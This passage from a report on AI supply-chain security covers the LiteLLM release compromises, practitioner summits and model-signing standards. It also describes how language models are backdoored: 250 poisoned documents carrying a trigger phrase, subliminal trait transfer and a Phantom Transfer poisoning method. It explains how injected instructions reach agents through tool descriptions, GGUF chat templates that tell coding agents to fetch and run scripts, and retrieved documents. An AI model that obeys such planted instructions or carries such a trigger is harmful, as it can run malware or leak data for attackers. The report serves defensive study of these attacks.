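After March, LiteLLM separated its testing from its publishing and began to sign its Docker images. It also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named build system that uses short-lived credentials. This removed the kind of token that the attackers had stolen. In October a different attack succeeded anyway. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it back to a password published by accident in May, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the timeline:

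1. On 27 May an employee accidentally put the master key for LiteLLM's agent platform in a public file. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key.
2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that AI agents used to propose changes to code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository.
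3. The attacker used that access to steal tokens from two engineers.
4. On the morning of 21 October the attacker changed the release system so that it took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm".
5. One engineer's token started the release and the other's approved it. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC.

Normally the last step needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster.

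LiteLLM writes that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a user who verified the signature would have found nothing wrong. A build record might have revealed the extra hyphen in the false address, but only if it listed the repository the code came from. If it listed only the repository that ran the build, it would have shown the genuine address. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing a build's inputs, so users couldn't have counted on finding the false address.

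On 15 November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived certificates. The certificates would probably not have prevented the October attack, because the hijacked build system could have requested one itself. Requiring approval from the device in the office would have been a better defence, since the attacker had stolen only tokens.

A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malware 26 minutes after it appeared, and PyPI blocked the version about an hour and a quarter later. A firm that waited three days before installing new releases would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. But it would also get urgent security fixes three days late unless somebody approved an exception, and the delay helps only if other people examine new releases in the meantime.

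### Correct records for faulty software

After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI versions with their source code and listed them all as "clean". It later announced that eight of them, 1.81.16 and 1.82.0 to 1.82.6, contained a vulnerability in the code that checks users' access keys. The "clean" label was still correct, because nobody had tampered with the releases. The vulnerability came from a mistake by LiteLLM's own programmers.

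An outsider can also corrupt training data without breaking into anything, by publishing harmful text on a website and waiting for a producer to collect it. The producer's provenance record can still be accurate, with the correct address, date and hash for every page.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much text it would take to poison a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random nonsense. A model that learned the pattern would produce nonsense whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt.

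The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. This brought the total to 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each. To test a model, they gave it ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured how random its continuations were.

One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. The table shows how small a share of the training data those 250 documents made up, assuming they total about 420,000 tokens.

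| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team found a similar pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to the hospital firm's situation.

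Inspecting a sample of the data would be a weak defence. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data holds about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read a million documents chosen at random would have a 62 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 harmful documents, and might not recognise it as harmful.

The experiment trained models to produce nonsense, which is a simple behaviour and does little damage. The researchers don't know whether 250 documents could teach a model to write insecure code on command, or whether the result holds for models far larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker also has to get the documents past a producer's filters and into the training set. Later training may weaken the effect. Ars Technica reported that training on 50 to 100 examples of the model ignoring the trigger made the behaviour much weaker, and 2,000 almost removed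 it. However, a producer can write such examples only if it knows or can guess the trigger.

### Traits that pass between related models

Careful filtering may not protect a producer from such risks, because a filter can remove only what it detects. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reports that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and over 60 per cent afterwards, although the lists never contained the word.

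The researchers then tested a harmful trait, using a teacher that had learned to behave badly from training on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations from its lists. Students trained on these lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students trained on lists from normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. The researchers offer a mathematical explanation, which is simplest for a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and that training has moved the teacher's weights to θ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is small. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJd, where J measures how the output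 responds to small changes in the weights. One small training step moves the student's weights in the direction εJᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · εJᵀJd = ε‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst leaves it no closer. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would no longer hold. The result covers a single small step, so it explains why traits can spread but does not predict how strongly they will.

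Lineage therefore matters for safety as well as for licences. Suppose the hospital firm uses a language model to write 10,000 extra discharge letters for training its own model. If both models come from the same base, the letters could pass on a trait to the firm's model that no pharmacist would notice by reading them. The firm can reduce the risk by choosing a model from another family, but it needs to know both models' ancestry. If producers have not declared a parent, the firm would have to rely on comparing the models' answers.

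Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) traced the effect to a small number of tokens that teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly prevented the transfer, and even rewording the prompts was usually enough to prevent it. This suggests that the effect is fragile when nobody is trying to cause it.

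*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) describes a poisoning method that uses the 2025 discovery to cause such transfer deliberately. The method works through ordinary text and across different models, and it still worked when another model paraphrased every example. Using a different base model is therefore a useful precaution against accidental transfer, but not a reliable defence against an attacker.

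### Components that change after approval

So far the firm has been able to approve a fixed set of files. This is harder with an AI agent, a system in which a model can take actions by using other software. An agent may use small programs called connectors to reach tools such as a search engine or a prescribing system. Developers also share "skills", downloadable folders of instructions and scripts for a particular task. The agent's behaviour depends on all of these, and their suppliers can change them at any time.

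The connector postmark-mcp, an early example, let agents send email, and its first 15 versions did only that. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that the next version also sent a copy of every message to an address belonging to the connector's author. The author had published every version, so a signature check would have passed. Pinning would have kept the harmless version in place until somebody reviewed the new one.

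Tools create a further difficulty because the model reads a written description of each one to decide when and how to use it. Someone who controls the description can add instructions that the model may follow. A firm that hashes only a connector's code would not detect those instructions if the description came from a remote server.

Model files can carry instructions too. GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, stores the weights alongside a template that the software applies to every conversation. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious GGUF models that the security company malspark found in November 2026, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of the files contained a program for controlling Windows computers, placed after the weights in a section that the software for running models does not read. On 26 November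 the uploader changed the template so that the models' replies included a command to start the program.

Anyone who downloaded one of these two models before that date has the program but not the command that starts it. Pinning would therefore have kept the program from starting but not removed it from the model. The other three models had templates with instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. A safe file format doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the file only supplies text and the agent acts on it.

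Documents can have the same effect. Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. CoSAI warns that such documents can contain hidden instructions, for example to reveal confidential information. CoSAI also counts the search system as part of the supply chain, because someone who altered it could give the model the wrong passages.

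The hospital firm could treat each of these components differently:

| Component | What can change | What the firm can fix or record | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector on the firm's server | Code and tool descriptions | One version of both, with their hashes | Faults in the approved version |
| Connector run by another company | Anything behind the interface | A hash of the descriptions, checked at each connection | Changes in what the tool does |
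| Downloadable skill | Instructions, scripts and whatever they fetch | A reviewed copy on the firm's server | Content fetched while it runs |
| Drug reference | Doses and warnings, perhaps weekly | Each edition's signature and hash | Errors by the publisher |
| Doctors' notes | Everything, with every patient | Which notes went into each letter | Hidden or mistaken instructions |

Nobody can approve every doctor's note in advance. A patient might have pasted website text into a message that became part of their record, and the model could follow that text as an instruction. The firm can log which notes the model used, which would help explain a bad letter afterwards, but to prevent harm it has to limit what the model can do. A tool that can only draft letters for a doctor to review is much safer than one that can also send them and change prescriptions.

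### What has to accompany provenance

Isolation would have limited several of these attacks even where every provenance check failed. The fake OpenAI repository downloaded its malware from the internet, so a test machine without a connection would not have received it. In the Vertex AI demonstration, the researchers reached only a separate environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's systems.

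The October attack on LiteLLM also spread because of excessive permissions. The agents needed a token that could propose changes to certain repositories, but they had one that could change everything. If LiteLLM had restricted the token, the attacker would have needed another way to reach the release system.

Monitoring helps when malicious code has already got through. The March malware sent stolen secrets to models.litellm.cloud, which LiteLLM did not own. A server that could contact only approved addresses would have blocked the message and alerted the firm. An approved connector is harder to monitor because it is meant to send data. The hidden copies that postmark-mcp made could have looked like ordinary email unless somebody checked the recipients.

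Isolation and monitoring might not reveal that a model had learned the wrong dose, because writing a letter with the wrong dose looks like normal activity. To catch this, the firm needs to repeat its pre-release behaviour tests whenever the model, a tool description or the drug reference changes. Those tests can still miss a hidden trigger, so a doctor has to read the letters too.

### Finding who is affected

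After the March attack on LiteLLM, users found it hard to tell from the installation time alone whether they had installed a harmful version, because accounts of the timing differ. The company wrote that the harmful versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives 13:38 as the time PyPI blocked them, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM also warned anyone who had installed the program without pinning its version at any time up to 16:00.

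LiteLLM published scripts that searched the logs of users' automated builds for the two version numbers. By default the scripts examined only builds that started between 08:00 and 12:44. If NHS Digital's time is right, a firm that ran them unchanged could have missed an infected build at 13:00 and concluded that it was safe. A firm that had recorded the version and hash of every installed package could have searched those records for the false versions, whenever the build ran.

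Such a record also has to include packages that other packages install. LiteLLM warned that some users had received its package through agent frameworks and connectors without choosing it. They might not have known they used LiteLLM, and an inventory of only the components they had chosen would not have listed it.

Searching by hash can miss near-copies of a malicious file. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, from another uploader, containing nearly the same malicious script as the fake OpenAI repository but with a different hash. The researchers linked them because both scripts fetched commands from the same web address. As well as hashes, a firm should therefore keep the files it has approved, or at least a log of the addresses they contact.

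Attackers may try to destroy the evidence. In October the intruder deleted the records of LiteLLM's release runs within 15 minutes of publishing the false version. An entry in a public transparency log would have survived, and investigators could have learned from it when the version was released and which identity signed it, but not who had stolen that identity.

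## What do practitioners agree on when they compare practices in private?

LiteLLM published detailed accounts of how attackers entered its systems, but many companies prefer not to disclose such details. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds in 2023 after the attack on its software, and the case ended only in November 2025. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) report that participants in a private meeting cited this lawsuit as an example of the legal risk in sharing vulnerability information. At such meetings, security staff from different organisations can compare their practices without being publicly named.

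The Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2) organised the meeting. It is a research centre at North Carolina State University and three other American universities, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Its researchers have held these meetings, which they call summits, since 2021. Their published reports describe how large organisations handle outside software and, increasingly, outside AI models.

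### How the summits work

According to S3C2's *Secure Software Supply Chain Summits*, the centre invites companies or government agencies of different sizes and fields. To keep the group small enough for honest conversation, each sends only one person, except the host, which may send more. The invitees vote beforehand on the topics for six panels.

The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use whatever they hear, but may not reveal who said it or who attended. An engineer can therefore describe a failed check without customers or rivals learning which company ran it.

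*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) describes how the discussion becomes a report. In March 2025 a researcher opened each panel with prepared questions, while two professors and two doctoral students took notes. The students drafted the report, the professors revised it, and the participants and other researchers at the centre then reviewed it. This review lets participants correct mistakes but also remove anything embarrassing. The reports mention no audio recording, so nobody outside the room can compare the summary with what people said.

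### When AI models reached the agenda

*S3C2 Summit 2202-09* (Tran, Acar and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19 practitioners met in September 2022 and discussed six topics, none of which was AI. *S3C2 Summit 2023-06* (Enck, Acar and colleagues, 2023) lists language models alongside older subjects, such as software inventories, on the agenda of a June 2023 meeting of 17 people from 13 government agencies. American officials and industry leaders also discussed the security of AI packages, such as the PyTorch training library, at a separate meeting that year, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Gathers US Government and Industry Leaders at Secure Open Source Software*. But AI was not yet a regular topic, and the industry meeting of November 2023 had no panel on it (Zahan, Acar and colleagues, 2024, *S3C2 Summit 2023-11*).

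*S3C2 Summit 2024-03* (Tystahl, Acar and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants at the March 2024 summit worried that they could not tell whether a model had been poisoned. One told the group that "LLMs generally make supply chain security worse".

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a September 2024 meeting of 12 practitioners from 9 companies. One participant called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model came from its named author. The report's open questions include how anyone can know that a version of Llama on Hugging Face is Llama, and which of a model's files should go into a hash. All the participants agreed that the language model supply chain deserved serious attention in its own right.

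The OMS signing format addressed much of this in 2025, at least for models signed by their producers, but the reports on the July and September 2025 meetings don't mention it. Those reports are summaries of a few pages and leave out a great deal. Still, the omission suggests that model signing had not become part of most participants' daily work.

The September 2024 meeting also revealed a rule that suits software better than AI. Some companies had banned prebuilt binary files so that everything they ran came from a build system they trusted. Model weights are binary files too, and a company can't rebuild a large model from source as it would a program, so a company that applied the ban strictly couldn't use outside models.

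### Three meetings in 2025

On 6 March 2025, 18 practitioners from 17 organisations met, but they spent little of the day discussing where models come from. During the panel on build systems, one participant said that models are hard to manage, partly because they may depend on other models, and that a repository manager such as Artifactory could help. A repository manager is a company's own store of outside components. Developers fetch the approved copy from it instead of from the internet, so it could serve as the hospital firm's registry. But it only stores what someone puts in it, and that could include a forged model.

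Some of the March participants could use only language models that their organisations had approved. Participants also thought that newer models from Hugging Face might be riskier than popular ones, but the false OpenAI repository showed a year later that popularity is weak evidence of safety. The summary at the end of the report describes a discussion of how to ensure the "provenance and integrity" of AI models. The account of the panel supports much less than that, with only two sentences on the subject.

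On 9 July, 12 participants from 6 US government agencies noted that a public model can be vulnerable even if people have downloaded it millions of times. They wanted an AI inventory to show what information had gone into a model. Such inventories had begun to appear, but "everybody is doing it differently". The participants thought an inventory should cover how a system operates as well as its model and data, but warned against including everything. They could not say what the minimum fields should be, which the G7 list addressed ten months later.

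The officials also doubted that AI companies would cooperate, because ordinary software vendors often didn't. Some vendors had sent partial inventories, or had said that a product used open-source software without listing the packages. One participant had found that a large agency could use its size to press vendors for more information. Smaller agencies lacked that power, and sometimes no other vendor sold what they needed.

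In July, one participant also suggested that reviewers could vet public models much as research conferences examine the code and data behind papers. Participants also argued that a system built on a language model is still software, so agencies should record its flaws in the existing public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That works well for a bug in the library that loads the model, but less well for the altered discharge letters, because the model could write the wrong dose even if every line of the hospital firm's code were correct.

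On 15 September, 10 practitioners from 8 companies discussed the most ambitious ideas of the year. Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, report that the group wanted to treat models, datasets, fine-tuning pipelines and the actions of AI agents as supply-chain artefacts. Each would have records modelled on SLSA and on GUAC, an open-source tool that joins supply-chain records into one searchable graph. The proposals included:

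- recording the source of training data and keeping hashes
- signing an attestation for each step of training
- giving every agent an identity of its own, and a clear owner
- connecting Hugging Face and companies' internal model services to existing provenance frameworks
- training on sensitive data, such as health records, inside secure enclaves
- recording provenance when a model is used, as well as when it is trained

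For the hospital firm, the last of these could mean recording which model version, notes and drug reference edition were used to produce each letter.

Participants said that, in practice, their teams relied on supplier agreements, internal checks and their lawyers' approval when choosing models, and considered where their data would be stored. Some organisations blocked or tightly restricted connectors between agents and internal systems. Nobody in the report describes rejecting a model because it lacked a signed training record.

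Over the year, the discussions moved from storing models to listing their contents, and then to signing records of how they were made. This apparent progress may be due as much to the order in which the three groups met as to any change of mind, because the groups had different jobs. Officials who buy software have an obvious interest in inventories, as do engineers who run build systems in build records.

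Enck (2026) says in a conference keynote, *Securing the Software Supply Chain*, that the centre holds three summits a year and publishes reports on them. No report on a 2026 meeting seems to have appeared yet, but this is weak evidence that the meetings didn't take place, because earlier reports came out two to ten months after the event.

### Complaints that keep coming back

Four complaints recur, though not equally often. A dash in the table means that the report on that meeting doesn't record the complaint.

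| Complaint | 2023 and 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories are hard to trust | Buyers have to take the vendor's word | Tools disagree, and some suppliers hide problems | Vendors send partial lists | — |
| SLSA is hard to apply | Producers vouch for their own level | A new version forced one company to redo its work | The framework is still changing | Many don't know how to interpret the levels |
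| Keys and passwords are hard to manage | Old build systems handle them badly | — | — | Replacing keys takes effort, and artefacts outlive them |
| Nobody can be sure what ran a build | Build identity gets too little discussion | — | Attestations need a formal identity | The central theme of the build panel |

The best-supported point of agreement is distrust of inventories. In September 2024, participants knew of only one way to verify a vendor's inventory, taking the product apart, and nobody had a sustainable way to do it. By July 2025, one official had asked for a product's source code and generated an inventory from it. Outside the meetings, Prado and colleagues measured how far three popular tools disagree about the same software, so the complaint does not depend on anyone's recollection.

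Timing is part of the trouble with SLSA. One March participant had worked to meet version 0.1, then had to change the implementation when version 1.0 came out. Producers also commonly declare their own level, and the September 2024 group warned that such declarations can be misleading or invented, which a customer who doesn't understand the levels is unlikely to notice.

Key management is less clearly a recurring theme, because the problems raised are related but need separate solutions. Zahan and colleagues describe the difficulty of handling passwords and other secrets in old build systems, while the September 2025 group discussed replacing signing keys and verifying artefacts that stay in storage for years.

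The last row concerns workload identity, the identity of the job that did the work rather than of the person or company behind it. If every program in the hospital firm's cloud account can sign under the firm's name, a valid signature does not distinguish the approved fine-tuning run from an engineer's experiment with unapproved letters. The September 2025 participants wanted registries to verify which job was uploading an artefact before accepting it.

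The September report presents workload identity as a significant new theme, but participants in November 2023 had already said that it was replacing stored passwords as a way for programs to log in. The report also lists builds without network access as a new idea, though the 2023 group had discussed those too. The report therefore seems to use "new" for subjects that received new attention, even if people had raised them before.

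### Shared complaints and shared techniques

Practitioners agree on a problem much more easily than on what to do about it. Complaining together that they can't verify a model's origin doesn't help any of them verify one. A technique is shared only if several organisations use it and describe it well enough for others to copy.

The reports contain some techniques of this kind, mostly for controlling what enters an organisation. Companies fetch outside packages through an internal store that scans them on arrival. They pin the add-ons in their build systems to exact versions, and build on container images (packaged software environments) from publishers they trust. For AI, the closest equivalents are lists of approved models and limits on connectors. These controls limit which models and tools staff may use, but they don't establish how those models and tools were made.

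One of the few techniques with a measured result was organisational. A March participant's company began to require someone from the business side at the meetings where teams chose what to improve, after teams had promised security improvements and failed to deliver them because their business managers gave them no time. Completion rose from 40 to 90 per cent. The Chatham House Rule keeps the company anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask how many teams it counted or what it meant by completion.

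The 2025 groups shared a complaint about model provenance and some promising proposals. None of the three reports describes an organisation that routinely verifies model signatures or requires signed training records. The groups agreed to some extent on what a record should contain, particularly in September, but the reports don't describe anyone who had produced such a record and found it useful.

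### What participants still dispute

Practitioners who otherwise share the same goal disagree about reproducible builds, where two builds of the same software give identical files. In March 2025, some participants thought these were achievable with enough work and would satisfy most of SLSA's requirements. Others found them interesting but saw no practical value in them, and preferred a signed record of a single build. One participant suggested aiming first for software that a company can rebuild at all, even if the files differ.

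Experience supports both sides of the debate over reproducible builds. One company represented at the November 2023 meeting had managed to rebuild 40 per cent of 10,000 packages, a real achievement that still left 6,000 it had not rebuilt. A participant in March 2024 considered reproducibility a low priority because 96 per cent of vulnerable downloads involved flaws that were already known. An exact rebuild of a package reproduces its flaws. But a second build on separate machines might reveal that the build system was compromised, which a signed record can't.

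The September 2025 group suggested running builds in parallel and investigating any difference. This could work well for the software around a model but would work badly for training a large model, because training runs differ even when nobody has tampered with them. The case for signed records is therefore stronger for models than for programs.

Participants also disagree about how far to trust the people who write software. Several in March favoured zero trust, which means treating every code change as possibly malicious, whoever made it. Some officials in July went further. Their organisations check the identity of every maintainer of the open-source software they use, and participants discussed banning software if the authorities found improper foreign influence.

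Other officials defended partial trust, based on different evidence for different products. The buyer of a commercial product can't see inside it, but knows the vendor and its past work, which partly makes up for this. The user of an open-source program may not know who the maintainers are, but can partly make up for that by reading the code and seeing how it developed.

An open-weight model falls between open-source software and a commercial product. Anyone can download the hospital firm's base model, as with open-source software, but nobody can read its weights as they would read code, and the laboratory has declined to name its training data. When deciding whether to trust the model, the firm therefore has to rely on what it knows about the laboratory, much as it would with a commercial product. A model with public training code and data would be closer to open-source software.

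The July group also proposed six explanations for why build systems remain insecure. The last column of the table gives the remedy each seems to require.

| Diagnosis | Example given in July | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has specified the goal precisely | SLSA is still evolving | Agree on requirements |
| The goal depends too much on each organisation's circumstances | None | Write guidance for particular settings |
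| The goal is clear, but the tools don't exist yet | None | Build them |
| The tools exist but are too hard to use | in-toto | Simplify them |
| The tools are usable, but nobody can easily show it | SCITT, an initiative on supply-chain integrity and transparency | Measure what they cost working teams |
| People are solving the wrong problem, or the market believes they are | Customers hand the whole task to one trusted company, such as Chainguard with its Linux distribution Wolfi | Examine that company closely |

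The group concluded that there was evidence for all six diagnoses and that the community was "currently scattered". The diagnoses cannot all explain the same problem. If good tools already exist and nobody uses them, money spent building more will be wasted.

The diagnoses are easier to reconcile if each applies to a different part of the problem. Model signing seems closest to the fifth, because the signing program is easy to run but hardly anyone has measured its use. Signed records of large training runs fit the third, because most of the systems are prototypes. AI inventories fitted the first in July 2025. A government that asked how to fix AI provenance in general could receive all three answers and find each correct.

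### How much the repetition proves

The 2025 meetings had 40 places for participants and represented at most 31 organisations, or fewer if any company attended both industry meetings. Groups this small can easily miss a practice. If one company in five routinely verified the signatures on its models, a random selection of eight companies would still have a 17 per cent chance of including none that did.

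The organisations were also not a random sample, since they already cared enough about software security to spend a day on it, and most of the March participants came from the technology sector. Other organisations probably have problems at least as bad, but fewer of them may use these techniques than the reports suggest.

One organisation may also have dominated the July meeting. If the centre kept to its rule of one person from each organisation except the host, five agencies sent one person each and the other seven people came from the host. The reports seldom give the number of people who held an opinion, so a view attributed to "participants" could be that of two people or ten, and those who kept silent may have disagreed.

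The questions also encouraged familiar answers. Four of the six sets of questions in September 2025 repeated those from March word for word, including the set on language models. That set covered how participants used AI to secure their supply chains, their policies on code-generating tools, and whether they had a process for choosing safe outside models. None of the questions mentioned datasets, training records or agents' identities. When participants raised these topics anyway, that was better evidence of real concern than another complaint about SLSA, because the question on build systems mentioned SLSA by name.

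Before each discussion in July, the researchers gave the officials an overview of two recent industry meetings. They had done much the same with government participants in June 2023. Officials who repeated an industry complaint had just heard it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The reports also sort each discussion into themes that continue from earlier meetings and new ideas, which gives their authors a reason to look for continuity.

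Some of the repetition is in the wording. Hamer and colleagues quote a July participant who found that using an inventory to identify changed components "seemed to be a big help". The two sentences this quotation comes from appear almost unaltered in Tystahl and colleagues' report on the March 2024 meeting. A second July quotation, about companies being embarrassed by their outdated software, matches wording in the same report. A third, on programming languages, repeats a sentence that introduced a panel in the September 2024 report and was not a participant's remark.

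Text from older reports most likely ended up in the new draft. If so, neither the researchers nor the participants noticed it when they reviewed the draft. These quotations should not count as evidence of what anyone thought in July 2025. The passages on AI inventories are more reliable in this respect, since neither industry report from 2024 contains anything like them.

### What candour adds

Despite these faults, the meetings produce admissions that a questionnaire would probably miss. One, in March, was that some companies left a product's version number unchanged to avoid providing a signed statement about its security, which was not required for software released before a certain date. Participants seemed to regard this as common knowledge. They also described suppliers who "greenwash" their inventories so that a product appears to have no security problems. A survey that asked whether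 a company produces inventories would count such a supplier as a success.

In November 2023 one participant admitted to having 25 separate build systems that did not communicate. A company in that position might have a sincere policy of recording provenance and still record it for only some of its builds. A single honest account is enough to show that the problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is.

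Surveys and systematic interviews are better suited to measuring how common something is. Enck's keynote cites two 2025 studies of practitioners. One was designed to measure how many software organisations had adopted particular supply-chain security tasks. The other examined how developers use tools that scan for vulnerable components, and found that developers need more context to judge the alerts. Summit participants make the same complaint, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because researchers from the same centre worked on both studies.

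Both studies concern ordinary software, so neither can show how many organisations check where their AI models come from. The audits of Hugging Face offer a partial comparison. Jewitt and colleagues found that few models have a declared training dataset, which supports the July officials' complaint that they can't tell what went into a model. But an audit of public pages covers only what producers disclose. A company might have obtained the missing information under contract or never asked for it, and the page on the hub would look the same either way.

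## How does informal agreement become shared practice?

Participants at the 2025 summit wanted evidence of where models came from and an agreed minimum for AI inventories. By then, engineers elsewhere had produced a signing format that NVIDIA was using, and the G7 cybersecurity agencies were about to start drafting their list of inventory elements. The two efforts proceeded very differently, and public records show most of the steps in both.

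### How model signing came into use

When Google proposed in 2023 that producers sign their models, Hugging Face already offered a way to do it. Uploaders could sign each change to a model with GPG, an older system in which people manage their own keys, but hardly anyone did. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found that about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes in 2023 were signed, and only 296 of the signatures were valid. Outsiders could not check the signatures themselves, because Hugging Face displayed the result of its own check but did not publish the keys, and it declined the researchers' request for access. Chaudhuri and colleagues think the work of managing keys put people off.

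Google's answer was Sigstore, which needs no long-lived keys. Google also set out four changes that it wanted from the rest of the industry.

| Google's proposal in 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Training software signs a model on saving it and checks it on loading it | A separate free program does both; Google was still seeking automatic signing in 2025 |
| Hubs put a badge on signed models | NVIDIA's hub does; Kaggle tried it in a prototype |
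| Signing works for very large models | Version 1.0 of the program handles any size |
| Producers publish SLSA records of training | Mostly prototypes and experimental tools |

Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work in an OpenSSF working group, and took about a year to reach version 1.0 of the program. NVIDIA began signing its models in March 2025, the first stable version came out in April, and the group published the specification in June. Unusually for a standard, the specification described a program that already worked and that NVIDIA, which helped write the specification, was already using.

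The launch announcements don't mention any disputes, but they list what the group postponed. Maruseac and colleagues left signatures for datasets until after version 1.0, and planned to work with CoSAI on the missing fields for training data and hardware. One change since 2023 looks like a concession to companies with their own signing systems. Google had recommended Sigstore, but OMS also accepts ordinary keys and company certificates. Maruseac and colleagues explain that this lets organisations adopt OMS without changing how they manage keys.

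NVIDIA's hub is the only one with documented routine use of OMS. OpenSSF writes that the partners "integrated" OMS into both NVIDIA's hub and Kaggle, but the same case study calls the Kaggle work a prototype and an experiment. Checking signatures has spread more slowly than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a study of how servers fetch models, found in July 2026 that producers had begun to sign models but that enforcement at download "remains manual". The closest thing to an automatic check was an add-on, which Red Hat also distributes, that verifies a model before a program starts, but only if an administrator has labelled the program for checking.

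### From a volunteer group to the G7

The effort to create an AI bill of materials involved a wider group of people from the start, and it produced a document much sooner than a working practice. Volunteers from the software-inventory community around CISA formed a group in May 2024, according to *SBOM for AI Tiger Team Advances AI Transparency* (2025). One of its three leads worked for the software company SAP, and the other two worked for Cybeats and Manifest, which sell tools for managing inventories. The group's public minutes, *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*, also list people from CISA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Red Hat, Schneider Electric, several universities and, occasionally, Google and Microsoft.

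The volunteers spent their first year on what an inventory would be for and left its contents until later. They argued over scope, and in February 2025 some proposed folding intellectual property into the compliance section and dropping a section on secure design. The published summary of the June draft lists intellectual property among its topics but not secure design. The group also voted 13 to 4 for the name "AI SBOM" over "SBOM for AI". After a member from CISA promised an email about the decision, the draft still came out as *SBOM for AI Use Cases*. The G7 agencies also use "SBOM for AI".

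CISA's support was less reliable than the volunteers had hoped. In June 2025, *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA* (Livesay, 2025) reported that the agency would publish the document after a review. The August minutes give an "undefined timeline" for publication because CISA was waiting for new leadership. The volunteers broadly accepted a proposal to continue under OWASP instead. Meanwhile, they had turned to a list of minimum fields, aiming for ten, and were still comparing candidates at the end of September.

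The G7 agencies had started on their own list by then. Their June 2025 vision proposed some broad groups of elements as illustrations and recommended that experts work out the details. Italy's and Germany's cybersecurity agencies led this work between August 2025 and February 2026, with agencies from the other five countries and the European Commission. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that it decided by consensus, in online and hybrid meetings, and that it adjusted, added and removed some groups of elements. It does not name the removed groups or the countries that objected to them. It partly explains only one omission, an element for how much a system may decide on its own, by noting that different jurisdictions may handle this through their own safety rules.

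### What is known about influence

Practitioners asked for minimum fields at a meeting of American officials on 9 July 2025, and the G7 agencies published a set ten months later. The request can't have started the G7 project, because the G7 vision had recommended specifying the elements a month before the meeting. Someone at the meeting might have passed the idea on to the drafters, but the Chatham House Rule prevents outsiders from finding out.

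The case that the volunteers influenced the G7 list is stronger, but still unproven. CISA staff attended their meetings, and CISA co-published the list. But the list does not cite the volunteers' work. Its three references are the G7's own vision and two publications from Britain's cybersecurity agency. The only exchange of ideas recorded in the minutes went the other way, towards the volunteers. On 21 July 2025 Allan Friedman, whom the minutes list under CISA, answered a request for a short definition by pointing the volunteers to a paper from Germany's cybersecurity agency, one of the two agencies that led the G7 work.

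Friedman has since criticised the G7 list. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that it did not come from broad consultation. They also argue that a list that is "not mandatory" can't set a minimum standard, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently. The last objection is the most useful, because two suppliers could both complete that element and still give a buyer nothing to compare. Friedman is not a neutral judge, since he led the earlier American work on software inventories, which did rest on open consultation. The memo also recommends that a neutral non-profit convene the next round, a role his own institute could fill.

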